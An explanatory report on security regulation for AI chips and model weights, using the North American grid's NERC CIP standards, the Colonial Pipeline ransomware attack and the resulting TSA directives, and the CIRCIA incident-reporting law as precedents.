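# Security regulation of semiconductors, AI accelerators and model weights

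## Chips, accelerators and model weights, and what a security rule can require

Security regulation is the set of laws, standards and government orders that require companies to protect systems that other people depend on. Most of it developed around critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health. The United States lists 16 such sectors, including energy and water. A company that runs a major power line or pipeline there has to secure its computers, check its suppliers and report serious attacks to the government.

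Over the past decade governments have begun to make similar demands of companies that make or use semiconductors, the chips in electronic devices. Much of the recent attention has gone to AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors, which are chips built to speed up the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The rest has gone to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model.

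An accelerator passes through companies on three continents before anyone switches it on, and anyone with access to a model weights file can copy it. A substation, by contrast, stays where its owner built it, in one country and under one regulator.

### One accelerator, from design to data centre

Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chip starts in the United States as a set of files that describe its physical layout. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends the files to a manufacturer. Designing a chip at this level takes companies with tens of thousands of employees a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A leading chip costs more than $500 million to design, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also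 design accelerators, but Nvidia is far ahead. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use.

The files go to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes chips to other companies' designs on silicon wafers about 30 centimetres across. TrendForce estimated that TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, as 蘇 (2026) reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. Nearly all chips as advanced as the B300 come from TSMC, mostly from its plants in Taiwan, though the company is investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC relies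 on ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that pattern the finest features on a wafer.

The processor needs very fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make most of it. SK hynix had roughly 50% of the revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the big US designers' spending on components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

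The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which places them next to the processor on a thin silicon wiring layer. This step, called advanced packaging, is a separate chokepoint. Four US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) take 80 to 85% of TSMC's packaging capacity, and the market researcher IDC (2026) reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month.

Server assemblers, such as Foxconn of Taiwan and Dell of the United States, mount the finished accelerator packages in servers with processors, networking and cooling, and ship the servers to data centres. A chip may therefore belong to one or more intermediaries before it reaches the company that will use it, and weeks or months can pass between delivery and first use.

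According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies also build abroad, so ownership doesn't show where the capacity is located. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

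Huawei's accelerators, about 6% of the chips sold in 2025, come from a separate supply chain because US export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods go to certain buyers, cut the company off from TSMC. Other companies' chips depend on plants and suppliers regulated by at least four governments, those of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States.

### What model weights are and where copies sit

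Training an AI model means adjusting a long list of numbers until the model does its task well. When training ends, the developer has a file of those numbers and no longer needs the training data or most of the computing power used in training. Someone who copied the file could run the model on their own accelerators without paying for any of the training, and could retrain it to remove any restrictions the developer built in.

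A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, keeps copies of a model's weights in several places. Snapshots accumulate on the training cluster during training. Once the model is on sale, every data centre that answers customers' requests needs a copy in its accelerators' memory. Cloud companies also hold copies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the large ones sell access to OpenAI and Anthropic models through their own services.

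The developer often does not own these machines. OpenAI rents most of its computing capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its capacity from Amazon and Google. Most of OpenAI's contracts run for years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably work mainly on hardware that their parent companies own.

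The people who could reach a copy of a model's weights include the developer's own researchers and engineers, who handle weights as part of their job, and many people who do not work for the developer. The cloud company's administrators control the machines, its technicians can touch the hardware, and the makers of the software on those machines may be able to gain access through an update. Ordinary customers only send the model questions and receive answers, and the file never leaves the data centre. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

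### Three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists divide protection into three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or copy something. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission. Availability means that it works when people need it.

Stealing a model's weights is a breach of confidentiality. The owner still has the weights afterwards, may not notice the theft, and cannot usefully recover the stolen copy. The potential harm is hard to judge. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out that AI lacks the precedents that nuclear energy and electric power offer for how a company's security lapse can hurt the public. They conclude that the case for strict rules depends largely on how dangerous policymakers expect the models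 to become.

A chip has integrity if no one has tampered with it. Someone at a design firm, a factory or an assembler could in principle add a circuit or change the built-in software so that the chip leaks data or shuts down on command. In the best-known dispute over tampering, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims, which CSIS traces to US experts, that the chips could track their users' location or let someone disable them remotely. Nvidia denied building in any such feature, and no tampering has been proven. Customers have little means of checking the denial, because each chip arrives as a sealed package of billions of transistors.

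A halted factory is a failure of availability. If an earthquake, a blockade or an intrusion into control systems halted TSMC's advanced plants, most of the world's supply of new accelerators would stop, and no other manufacturer has the capacity to take over. In an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Daniel Carey modelled a shock to Taiwan's output and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions of chip supply. Milder shortages have already occurred without any attack. Packaging capacity limited accelerator production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the limit later in 2025.

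Every asset can lose confidentiality, integrity or availability. Someone could steal a chip's design files, or alter a model during training so that it gives misleading answers. But the priorities differ. Grid and pipeline operators worry most about availability, because people notice at once when the power or fuel stops. For an unpublished model, the main worry is confidentiality, and a breach can go unnoticed.

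### What a rule can ask a company to do

Security rules for infrastructure mostly impose some mix of three duties: to protect one's own systems, to vet suppliers, and to report incidents. The binding standards for the North American high-voltage grid impose all three.

Some security rules require organisations to protect their own systems. US rules for chemical plants, for example, required those with dangerous stocks to deter theft, control who comes in and secure their computers. Supplier vetting rules limit which suppliers a buyer may use. US federal agencies are supposed to use only cloud services authorised under a security programme called FedRAMP, and a provider that falls out of compliance can lose its authorisation. Reporting duties give the government, and sometimes the public, information that the victim would often prefer to keep quiet. American hospitals and insurers must report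 breaches of patient records, and the health department lists on a public website those that affect more than 500 people.

The choice among these duties matters a good deal for AI because developers rent data centres. A law that required OpenAI or Anthropic to protect only the systems it owns would miss most of the machines that store its weights. To cover those machines, a government has to make the developer responsible for its cloud suppliers or regulate the cloud companies directly. Accelerators raise the same problem further up the supply chain. Nvidia can protect its design files in its own offices, but whether the finished chip matches the design also depends on TSMC, the memory makers and the server assemblers.

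### RAND's four parts of a working regime

A security requirement does little unless someone can hold companies to it. Mitch and colleagues compared US security regimes in fields including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards, and found that all of them had four parts: a capable overseer, security requirements, verification and enforcement. Where one of these parts was weak, more companies failed to meet the requirements.

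The overseer can be a government agency, an industry body or a combination, but it needs legal authority, technical knowledge and enough staff. An understaffed overseer struggles. The US office that enforces the security of health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had 60, while complaints and breaches rose sharply.

Security requirements set the standard by which the overseer judges a company. They also give a firm less reason to skimp on security if it trusts its rivals to meet the same standard. RAND has already drafted a possible standard for model weights, a scale of five security levels.

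Verification means checking compliance through audits, inspections, automated scans or required reports. The US Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own compliance. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found some without multifactor authentication, a basic protection that requires more than a password to log in. The department has since moved many contractors to outside assessment.

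Enforcement gives the company a reason to comply, through fines, public exposure or the loss of a licence or contract. Its effect depends on what the company stands to lose. A nuclear plant cannot run without its licence, but a firm that finds the rules for classified work too burdensome can give up that work. Regulators use penalties sparingly and usually first ask for a plan to fix the problem.

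These findings are about compliance, which is easier to observe than security. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regime protects its industry best, because companies publish so little about how well their defences work.

### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

A security rule can be prescriptive, specifying the measures a firm must take, or performance-based, specifying the result and letting the firm choose how to achieve it.

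The payment card industry's data standard is largely prescriptive. Shops, banks and payment processors that handle card data must control access to their networks in specified ways, map exactly where card data flows, and test their defences by set procedures. Such detailed rules can work because these companies handle similar data on similar systems. A company may still use a different measure if it can show that it meets the same objective.

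The chemical plant rules instead set 18 performance standards and let each site write its own security plan, which the government then reviewed. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a university building that stores dangerous chemicals for research. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would make little sense on an open campus, where controlling entry to the building works better.

A company can comply with every prescriptive rule and mistake that for being secure, although one security manager whom the RAND team interviewed preferred such rules because they made clear what to do. Performance-based rules require more expertise. Companies need people who can assess risks and write a credible plan, which small health-care providers have found hard, and regulators need people who can judge those plans.

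Flexible rules can also become outdated. An official review in 2020 found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and the programme's legal authority lapsed in 2023. A regulator of frontier AI would have fewer plans to review, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Mitch and colleagues think this could allow rules to be tailored more closely to each firm.

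## The electricity grid: from voluntary guidance to binding security standards, 1965 to 2026

The binding security standards for the North American high-voltage grid grew out of blackouts, and neither of the two most important involved an attack. On 9 November 1965, a protective relay in Ontario that engineers had set too low disconnected a heavily loaded power line. The line's electricity shifted to neighbouring lines, which overloaded and disconnected in turn. Within minutes, more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States lost power. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, and in 1968 the industry founded the body that is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write them.

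For more than three decades NERC could publish rules but not enforce them, and Mitch and colleagues found that some companies did not follow them. Utilities had weak incentives to comply because they share a grid and rely on one another for electricity in times of stress. A company that skimps on maintenance or training keeps the savings while its neighbours carry much of the risk, and a careful utility gains little from its own care if its neighbour is careless. NERC itself asked Congress for legal powers.

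A second major blackout, in 2003, settled the argument over whether grid reliability rules should be mandatory. In northern Ohio, the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines. On 14 August, a software fault silenced the alarms in its control room, and operators did not notice as one line after another touched a branch and shut off. The failure spread across eight states and Ontario and left about 50 million people without power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules, and its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties.

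Congress provided for binding reliability standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Under the new section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, certifies one organisation to write reliability standards, and these become binding once FERC approves them. FERC certified NERC in 2006. The act counted protection against cyberattacks as part of reliability, so NERC could also write security standards. FERC approved the first of these, the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP), in 2008. There are now 14, numbered CIP-002 to CIP-015, on subjects that include staff training, network perimeters and incident response.

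### How the industry writes a standard and FERC approves it

A standard usually starts with a written request describing a problem. NERC appoints a drafting team, mostly volunteers from utilities and their suppliers, which publishes a draft for comment. Companies and other interested parties that have signed up for the ballot then vote. At least three-quarters of them must take part, and two-thirds of the weighted vote must favour the draft. The weighting stops any one type of company from dominating. In January 2026, for example, a revision of the rule on reporting grid disturbances passed with 91%, according to a summary by New York State's reliability council, NYSRC (2026).

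NERC's board then adopts the draft and files it with FERC. FERC can approve the standard or send it back, but cannot rewrite it. It can also order NERC to deal with a particular risk, and the industry then works out how.

Adopting a standard takes years. In October 2022 a NERC review recommended stronger protection for the grid's smaller computer systems. NERC filed the resulting standard, CIP-003-11, in December 2024. FERC proposed to approve it in September 2025, and *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved it without changes in March 2026.

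Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 US professionals who work with the standards about problems with them, and presented the study, *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, at the computer security conference CCS. The interviews took place between May and July 2024 and lasted about an hour each. Nineteen of the professionals had put the standards into practice, 11 had helped to draft them and eight had audited compliance. They had 15 years' experience on average. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into themes and agreed closely. The sample leans towards people who have to comply, and the team recruited partly through its own contacts, so the counts describe those 22 people and not the industry.

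Seventeen people described drafting by consensus as slow. One drafter said a standard could need two to four years to take effect, by which time the technology might have changed. Another defended the long process because a careless rule can make the grid less reliable. Some small generators exist to restart the grid after a blackout, and the cost of full compliance could put them out of business.

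Seven interviewees blamed delays on relying on volunteers, who have to fit meetings around their jobs. Six said vendors had too many seats on drafting teams compared with utilities. Four saw conflicts of interest, and one drafter had watched people from small utilities join a team just to keep their own systems out of a standard.

NERC can develop standards faster. According to eight interviewees, NERC took about a year after an order from FERC to develop CIP-015, which requires utilities to monitor traffic inside their networks as well as at the edge. One former auditor doubted that people in the industry yet understood how much work the standard would create. FERC approved it in June 2025 and, in the same order, told NERC to modify it.

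### High, medium and low impact

CIP-002 determines how many of the requirements in the other CIP standards apply to a system. A utility lists the computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes, and classes each as high, medium or low impact according to what it controls. Systems at the largest control centres are high impact. Medium-impact systems include the shared controls of a power plant of at least 1,500 megawatts and the controls of transmission equipment that runs at 500 kilovolts or more. The remaining systems are low impact.

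Most of the requirements apply to high- and medium-impact systems. Their owners must, for example, check for new security patches at least every 35 days. Low-impact systems, which are the majority, require far fewer controls.

This sorting spares small operators considerable expense, but it works best against an attacker who strikes one site at a time. Dozens of small solar farms could together matter as much as a large power plant if an intruder could disconnect them all at once. *CIP Roadmap*, an article on NERC's January 2026 review of the standards, reports that operators depend on low-impact systems for a growing share of the grid. Its author, Georgoulis, is an analyst at one of the regional bodies that enforce the rules.

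CIP-003-11 is the response so far. It requires owners of low-impact systems to authenticate remote users, protect passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic. FERC counted 1,673 US companies subject to the CIP standards and estimated that the new paperwork would cost them about $25 million over three years, or roughly $15,000 each. It expected the 406 small companies among them to spend a further $19,000 each to implement the standard.

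Two members of the public told FERC that this was not enough. One, Tammer Haddad, objected that the standard requires utilities to detect an intrusion but not to respond to it. He cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign inside US infrastructure, and the attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline. FERC replied that low-impact operators already need an incident response plan and that NERC was considering further guidance. It declined to add response deadlines.

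The companies on FERC's list generate, transmit or balance electricity, or run certain distribution networks. The list does not include customers, although the growth of large data centres has prompted proposals to change that.

### What a utility must ask of its suppliers

Since October 2020, CIP-013 has required utilities to have a written plan for managing security risks from the suppliers of equipment, software and services for their high- and medium-impact systems. A senior manager must approve the plan at least every 15 months.

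The plan has to include a way of assessing the risks of a purchase before the utility makes it, and a way of raising six matters with the vendor. The utility must ask whether the vendor will:

- report security incidents in its own products or services
- coordinate its response with the utility
- say when one of its staff should no longer have access
- disclose known vulnerabilities
- help verify that software is genuine and unaltered
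- agree on controls for remote connections.

The duty falls on the buyer because FERC has no authority over the vendor. Section 215 covers the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, and a software company is normally none of these. When FERC ordered the standard in 2016, it said it was not placing obligations on vendors.

CIP-013 therefore has little hold over the vendor, which knows the most about the product. It does not require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts, and auditors are not allowed to judge a contract's terms or whether the vendor keeps to them. A utility can ask a large supplier for notice of vulnerabilities, be refused, record how it will manage the risk and still comply. A small utility buying from a global manufacturer has too little bargaining power to insist. The hope is that hundreds of buyers asking the same questions will change what vendors offer.

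CIP-013 is a performance-based standard, and some utilities have struggled with the freedom it gives them. One consultant told Sahin and colleagues that many utilities had not implemented a supply chain plan, partly because the standard requires a plan but doesn't specify what it should contain. Fourteen interviewees found performance-based standards challenging. Seven said that small utilities, which lack specialists, want step-by-step instructions, while large ones prefer to work out their own methods.

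FERC concluded that the standard had gaps, and in September 2025 its *Order No. 912* (2025) gave NERC 18 months to close them. The order concerns how utilities identify and respond to supplier risks (ReliabilityFirst, *Regulatory Affairs news highlights*, 2025) and whether the standards cover other devices on the same protected network. Under the project request that followed, which the energy industry standards board NAESB (2026) circulated, utilities would have to evaluate their vendors and equipment at fixed times and have a process to document, track and respond to every risk they find.

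NERC (2026) has said that utilities will still be able to design their own programmes. By July 2026 it had released a first draft of the new version, CIP-013-4, for comment and an initial vote. According to Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*, the record of each response would become evidence for auditors, which would be a problem for companies that now check a supplier once and file the result.

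### What a utility must report, to whom and how fast

For years the incident standard, CIP-008, required utilities to report only attacks that had compromised or disrupted grid operations. Utilities reported none in 2015 or 2016, although the federal team that helped companies with attacks on industrial control systems responded to 59 incidents in the wider energy sector in 2016. FERC's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018) directed NERC to require reports of attempted compromises as well.

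The version now in force, CIP-008-6, took effect in January 2021. It covers high- and medium-impact systems, the electronic perimeters around them, and the systems that control or monitor access. When FERC approved the change in 2019, it noted that a utility must report a compromise even if the affected system kept working.

Companies send their reports to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which NERC runs. US companies also send them to the federal government's cybersecurity centre, now part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

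A utility has one hour to report a compromise, and until the end of the next calendar day to report an attempt. The first report must describe, as far as the utility knows, how the attacker got in or tried to, how far the intrusion went and what effect it had on operations. The utility must report new information within seven days of establishing it.

The one-hour limit is less strict than it sounds, because the hour starts when the utility determines that a compromise has occurred, and an intruder may have been inside for months by then. One former auditor told Sahin and colleagues that a good share of utilities have no one watching for alerts around the clock, and staff in the middle of an attack think first about stopping it.

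Each utility also writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. All 22 interviewees said this kind of ambiguity made it hard to decide what to report. One said that utilities see hundreds or thousands of probes a day, so a company could report a lot of noise or nothing. Eight said that utilities hesitate to report promptly because they don't trust the agencies or don't know what will happen to them afterwards.

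### Audits, penalties and the $10 million case

Six regional organisations enforce the standards under NERC's supervision. At least every three years, they audit the companies that operate the transmission grid and balance supply with demand. They audit other companies less often. Auditors rely heavily on documents, so a utility has to do the work and be able to prove it. One consultant recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence. Nine interviewees described mock audits. One of these interviewees plays a hostile auditor and then an overly friendly one to teach staff not to volunteer information.

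Sixteen interviewees said that audits take staff away from running and maintaining the grid, and ten doubted that the security benefits justified the effort. Sixteen also complained of auditors who knew office computing but not the equipment that controls physical machinery. Offices routinely replace servers, but a controller in a power plant may have to run continuously, and a mistake can be dangerous.

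Fourteen said the standards allowed no margin for error. One of them pointed out that a utility installing 99.9% of its patches on time still has a violation to report.

When auditors find a violation, or a utility reports one itself, the regional organisation assesses how serious it was and proposes a penalty or negotiates a settlement. NERC reviews the result and files it with FERC. The penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it. The law set a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, which has since risen with inflation, but actual penalties are usually far lower.

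In the best-known case, NERC filed a settlement in January 2019 in which one company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations, an average of about $79,000 each. The penalty was a record for the security standards at the time. NERC classed 13 of the violations as a serious risk to the grid, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal. NERC put much of the blame on weak management involvement and on business units that did not work together. The company also agreed to reorganise its compliance programme.

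NERC withheld the company's name for security reasons. Press reports identified it as Duke Energy, as did one of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed. If that is right, the penalty amounted to less than four hours of the company's 2018 revenue of about $24.5 billion. The interviewee still thought the penalty had caught the industry's attention. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees considered fines essential, although 12 said they were not always large enough to deter, and seven thought they mattered less to wealthy companies.

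### How utilities recover the cost of security

Most large utilities can pass their compliance costs on to customers. The regulator of a monopoly utility sets rates that should cover its reasonable operating costs, taxes and depreciation, plus an allowed return on the money invested in its equipment. A security analyst's salary counts as an operating cost, which customers repay without a profit margin, while a monitoring system counts as an investment, on which the utility earns a return.

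Suppose a utility with one million customers spends $10 million on a monitoring system that lasts ten years, and its regulator allows a 7% return. In the first year, the utility can charge $1 million for depreciation and $700,000 for the return, before taxes, or $1.70 per customer. The annual charge falls as the system loses value.

FERC sets rates for interstate transmission, and the Federal Power Act requires it to let utilities recover costs they prudently incur to comply with the mandatory standards. State regulators decide whether utilities can recover most other costs. In 2023, FERC also introduced an incentive for utilities that go beyond the standards, which lets them treat some security expenses, such as subscriptions or training, as investments and earn a return on them for up to five years.

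Companies are not always sure to recover their security costs, and recovery can take time. A utility may wait a year or more for its next rate decision, and a regulator can refuse spending that it considers wasteful. Companies that sell power in competitive markets have no guaranteed recovery, and neither do chip designers or AI developers. City-owned utilities charge their own residents, and utilities in poor areas can afford little. Eighteen interviewees in the CCS study mentioned limited money or staff as an obstacle, and one described a small municipal utility that could hardly hire anyone because its employees had to live in the city. Shareholders, not customers, normally pay for fines.

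### Rules that fall behind the technology

Nineteen of the 22 interviewees called most of the CIP standards very prescriptive, and 16 worried that detailed rules become insecure if nobody updates them. For example, the password rule requires at least eight characters of three or more types, with regular changes. Security specialists now often prefer long, simple passphrases, but a utility cannot use one that lacks the required mix of characters.

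The original standards were also written for utilities that keep their hardware and software on their own premises. Many companies now run several virtual machines, meaning software that behaves like a separate computer, on one physical server. In July 2024, when virtual machines were already common, NERC asked FERC to approve 11 standards that would accommodate them, including updated versions of CIP-008 and CIP-013. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), FERC approved the standards in March 2026 and they take effect on 1 April 2028, almost four years after NERC's request.

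Cloud computing is harder to fit into the standards because another company owns the machines. According to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), NERC is exploring a "100-series" of standards that would supplement the existing ones and give utilities a more flexible way to comply when they use cloud services or other outside providers. Soo Jin Kim, NERC's vice president for engineering and standards, acknowledged to the American Public Power Association that the operating environment was changing faster than NERC could develop standards.

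Sahin and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of rule. A standard would set the result every utility must achieve, and optional detailed steps would give smaller companies a reliable way to achieve it. They also recommend short official clarifications between full revisions, and audits that focus on the systems whose loss would do the most damage. Fourteen interviewees liked the idea of longer gaps between audits for companies with good records.

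### Whether the standards have reduced harm

All 22 interviewees said the standards provide a security baseline for the industry, and Sahin and colleagues cite earlier research that credits them with reducing many cyber risks. Other studies in the same review found utilities treating compliance as a box-ticking exercise. This evidence covers practices and opinions, not how many attacks the standards prevented.

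Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the grid standards did not fully address the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework. The auditors also questioned whether the impact thresholds accounted for a coordinated attack on many smaller sites, a gap that CIP-003-11 began to close seven years later. Mitch and colleagues suggest that industry-led standards may be less stringent than government-written ones. The grid standards fit that pattern, although FERC's repeated orders have made them stricter than the industry was making them on its own.

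It is hard to tell from the record of blackouts how much the standards have helped. In their first 15 years, nobody publicly tied a North American blackout to a cyberattack, while hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015. But no such blackout had occurred in North America before 2008 either, and intruders may choose not to use the access they have. The Volt Typhoon hackers kept their access to some US infrastructure networks for years without causing an outage.

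A rise in incident reports since CIP-008-6 took effect could mean more attacks, better detection or a broader reading of what counts as an attempt. *Four Years In*, an analysis of reporting under that standard, points out that many near misses and attempted intrusions previously went unreported, so there is no reliable earlier figure for comparison.

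## Pipelines after the Colonial attack, and the general duty to report cyber incidents, 2021 to 2026

Pipelines had no binding security standards when the electric grid got its first in 2008. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had held authority over pipeline security since 2001, but it relied on voluntary guidelines and on reviews that companies could decline. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found that TSA's pipeline security branch had had between one and 14 staff since 2010 to oversee more than 2.7 million miles of pipeline.

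### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

The Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel 5,500 miles from Texas to the New York area and supplies about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had copied data from Colonial's business network, encrypted part of the network and demanded money to unlock it. By 6:10 a.m. staff had shut down the whole line.

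The attack on Colonial's office computers led the company to shut down its pipeline, although as far as investigators could tell, the attackers never reached the computers that run the pumps and valves. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told Congress that the company stopped the pipeline to keep the ransomware from spreading to those computers. Press reports gave another reason, that Colonial's billing system was down and it could not properly charge customers for fuel.

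The attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. No law required Colonial to protect the account with a second login step. TSA had offered the company a voluntary review of its computer security, which Colonial had put off during the pandemic.

Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The decryption tool it received was so slow that staff also relied on the company's backups. The line restarted on the evening of 12 May, after more than five days, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations in the south-east ran dry. In June the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin, by then worth about $2.3 million.

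Colonial called the FBI on the first morning but did not contact CISA, the federal agency that helps companies defend their networks. CISA's acting director told senators four days later that his agency had learned of the attack from the FBI.

### TSA's first two directives

TSA issued its first binding order on pipeline cybersecurity on 27 May 2021, less than three weeks after the attack. By law, the agency can skip the usual public comment on a security directive when it judges that the threat cannot wait. The order went to about 100 companies that ran the most critical pipelines. Each had to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare its practices with the voluntary guidelines within 30 days. In May 2022 TSA lengthened the reporting deadline to 24 hours, the same limit it had set for railways the previous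 December.

A second directive, issued in July 2021, required companies to put specific protections against ransomware in place by set dates, write a plan for recovering from an attack, and review the design of their networks. TSA kept the full text confidential to avoid helping attackers.

The oil and gas industry objected strongly. Trade groups complained that TSA had consulted them too briefly and that its measures for machinery were better suited to offices. A pipeline operator, for example, may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can install a software patch. Companies asked TSA to approve alternatives to measures they could not safely carry out, and the agency had few staff to consider the requests. Grid operators had raised similar complaints about the CIP standards, but utilities' own engineers had spent years drafting those.

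### The turn to performance-based rules

In July 2022 TSA replaced the second directive with a performance-based version. It set four results for companies to achieve:

- separate the office network from the control systems, so that the pipeline can keep running safely if one of them is compromised
- control who can get into critical systems
- monitor those systems continuously and detect intrusions
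- reduce the risk from unpatched software, starting with the most dangerous flaws.

The first result addresses Colonial's problem, because a company that trusts the separation between its office and pipeline control networks has less reason to shut down the pipeline when ransomware hits its office computers.

Each company submits a plan to TSA explaining how it will achieve the results. Once TSA approves the plan, it is binding, and inspectors can check whether the company follows it. The company must also have an incident response plan and a programme for testing its defences. In 2023 TSA began requiring companies to exercise parts of the response plan every year. Industry groups received this version much better, although it left TSA with about 100 different plans to judge. There is no public evidence on whether the directives have prevented attacks, since TSA publishes neither the plans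 nor its inspection results.

TSA's directives are temporary, and the agency has to renew them each year. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would keep the 2022 approach and extend it to railways and public transport. The rule would cover nearly 300 companies, including 115 of the country's roughly 2,100 pipeline operators, 73 freight railways and 34 passenger rail and transit operators. Most would have to evaluate their security every year, keep an approved plan and report incidents to CISA within 24 hours. About 71 bus companies would only have to report incidents. TSA estimated the cost at more than $2 billion over ten years. The comment period closed in February 2025, but TSA had not issued a final rule by the end of that year, so the directives remained the binding rules for pipelines.

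### A reporting law for every sector

The pipeline directives required pipeline operators to report attacks to CISA, but the same criminals were also attacking hospitals, food companies and city governments. Congress responded by passing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which President Biden signed on 15 March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns about the Colonial attack, the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers hid malicious code in a legitimate software update, and possible Russian cyberattacks after the invasion of Ukraine.

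CIRCIA requires a covered company to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The company must report the payment even if the attack itself was too minor to report. The law does not require any company to improve its security.

Congress left most of the definitions to CISA, which published its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, in April 2024. More than three dozen federal reporting requirements already existed, and every state had a law on data breaches, but no single agency could see attacks across all 16 sectors. CISA wants the reports so it can spot a campaign early, warn the next likely victims, and tell software makers which flaws attackers are using.

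### Who would have to report

Under the proposal, a company has to be in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and meet either a size test or a sector test. The size test covers any company too large to count as a small business under federal standards. Depending on the industry, the limit is between 100 and 1,500 employees or between $2.25 million and $47 million in annual revenue.

The sector tests bring in smaller organisations whose failure could do particular harm. These include water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, hospitals with at least 100 beds, and local governments serving populations of 50,000 or more. The tests also cover power companies that already report under CIP-008 and pipeline operators that report to TSA.

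The sectors are very broad. The government's plan for commercial facilities covers 1.1 million shops and shopping centres and nearly 1,400 casinos, and the plan for health care includes cemeteries. CISA estimated that its tests would leave 316,244 organisations covered. It expected them to file about 210,000 reports over 11 years, less than one each. The rule would cost industry $1.4 billion, or roughly $4,400 per organisation, with the largest share spent on reading and understanding it. The government would spend another $1.2 billion.

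Several commenters had argued before the proposal that size is a poor guide to importance. A small supplier may make a part that every power company needs, while a large restaurant chain could go offline without endangering anyone. CISA accepted that size does not show how critical a company is, but defended the test because large companies suffer a disproportionate share of attacks, are more likely to detect them and can more easily afford to report them. In one industry dataset, organisations with more than 1,000 employees accounted for 41% of the incidents in which the victim's size was known, although they make up about 0.1% of US employers. The 41% figure may partly reflect better detection at large companies, since the dataset will miss attacks that small companies never noticed.

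CISA also argued that it would receive too few reports to find patterns if it defined covered companies narrowly, because Congress had already limited which incidents companies must report.

### What counts as a substantial incident

An incident is substantial under the proposal if it has any one of four effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's information systems
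- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services
- unauthorised access that came through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host of the company's data or systems, or the supply chain.

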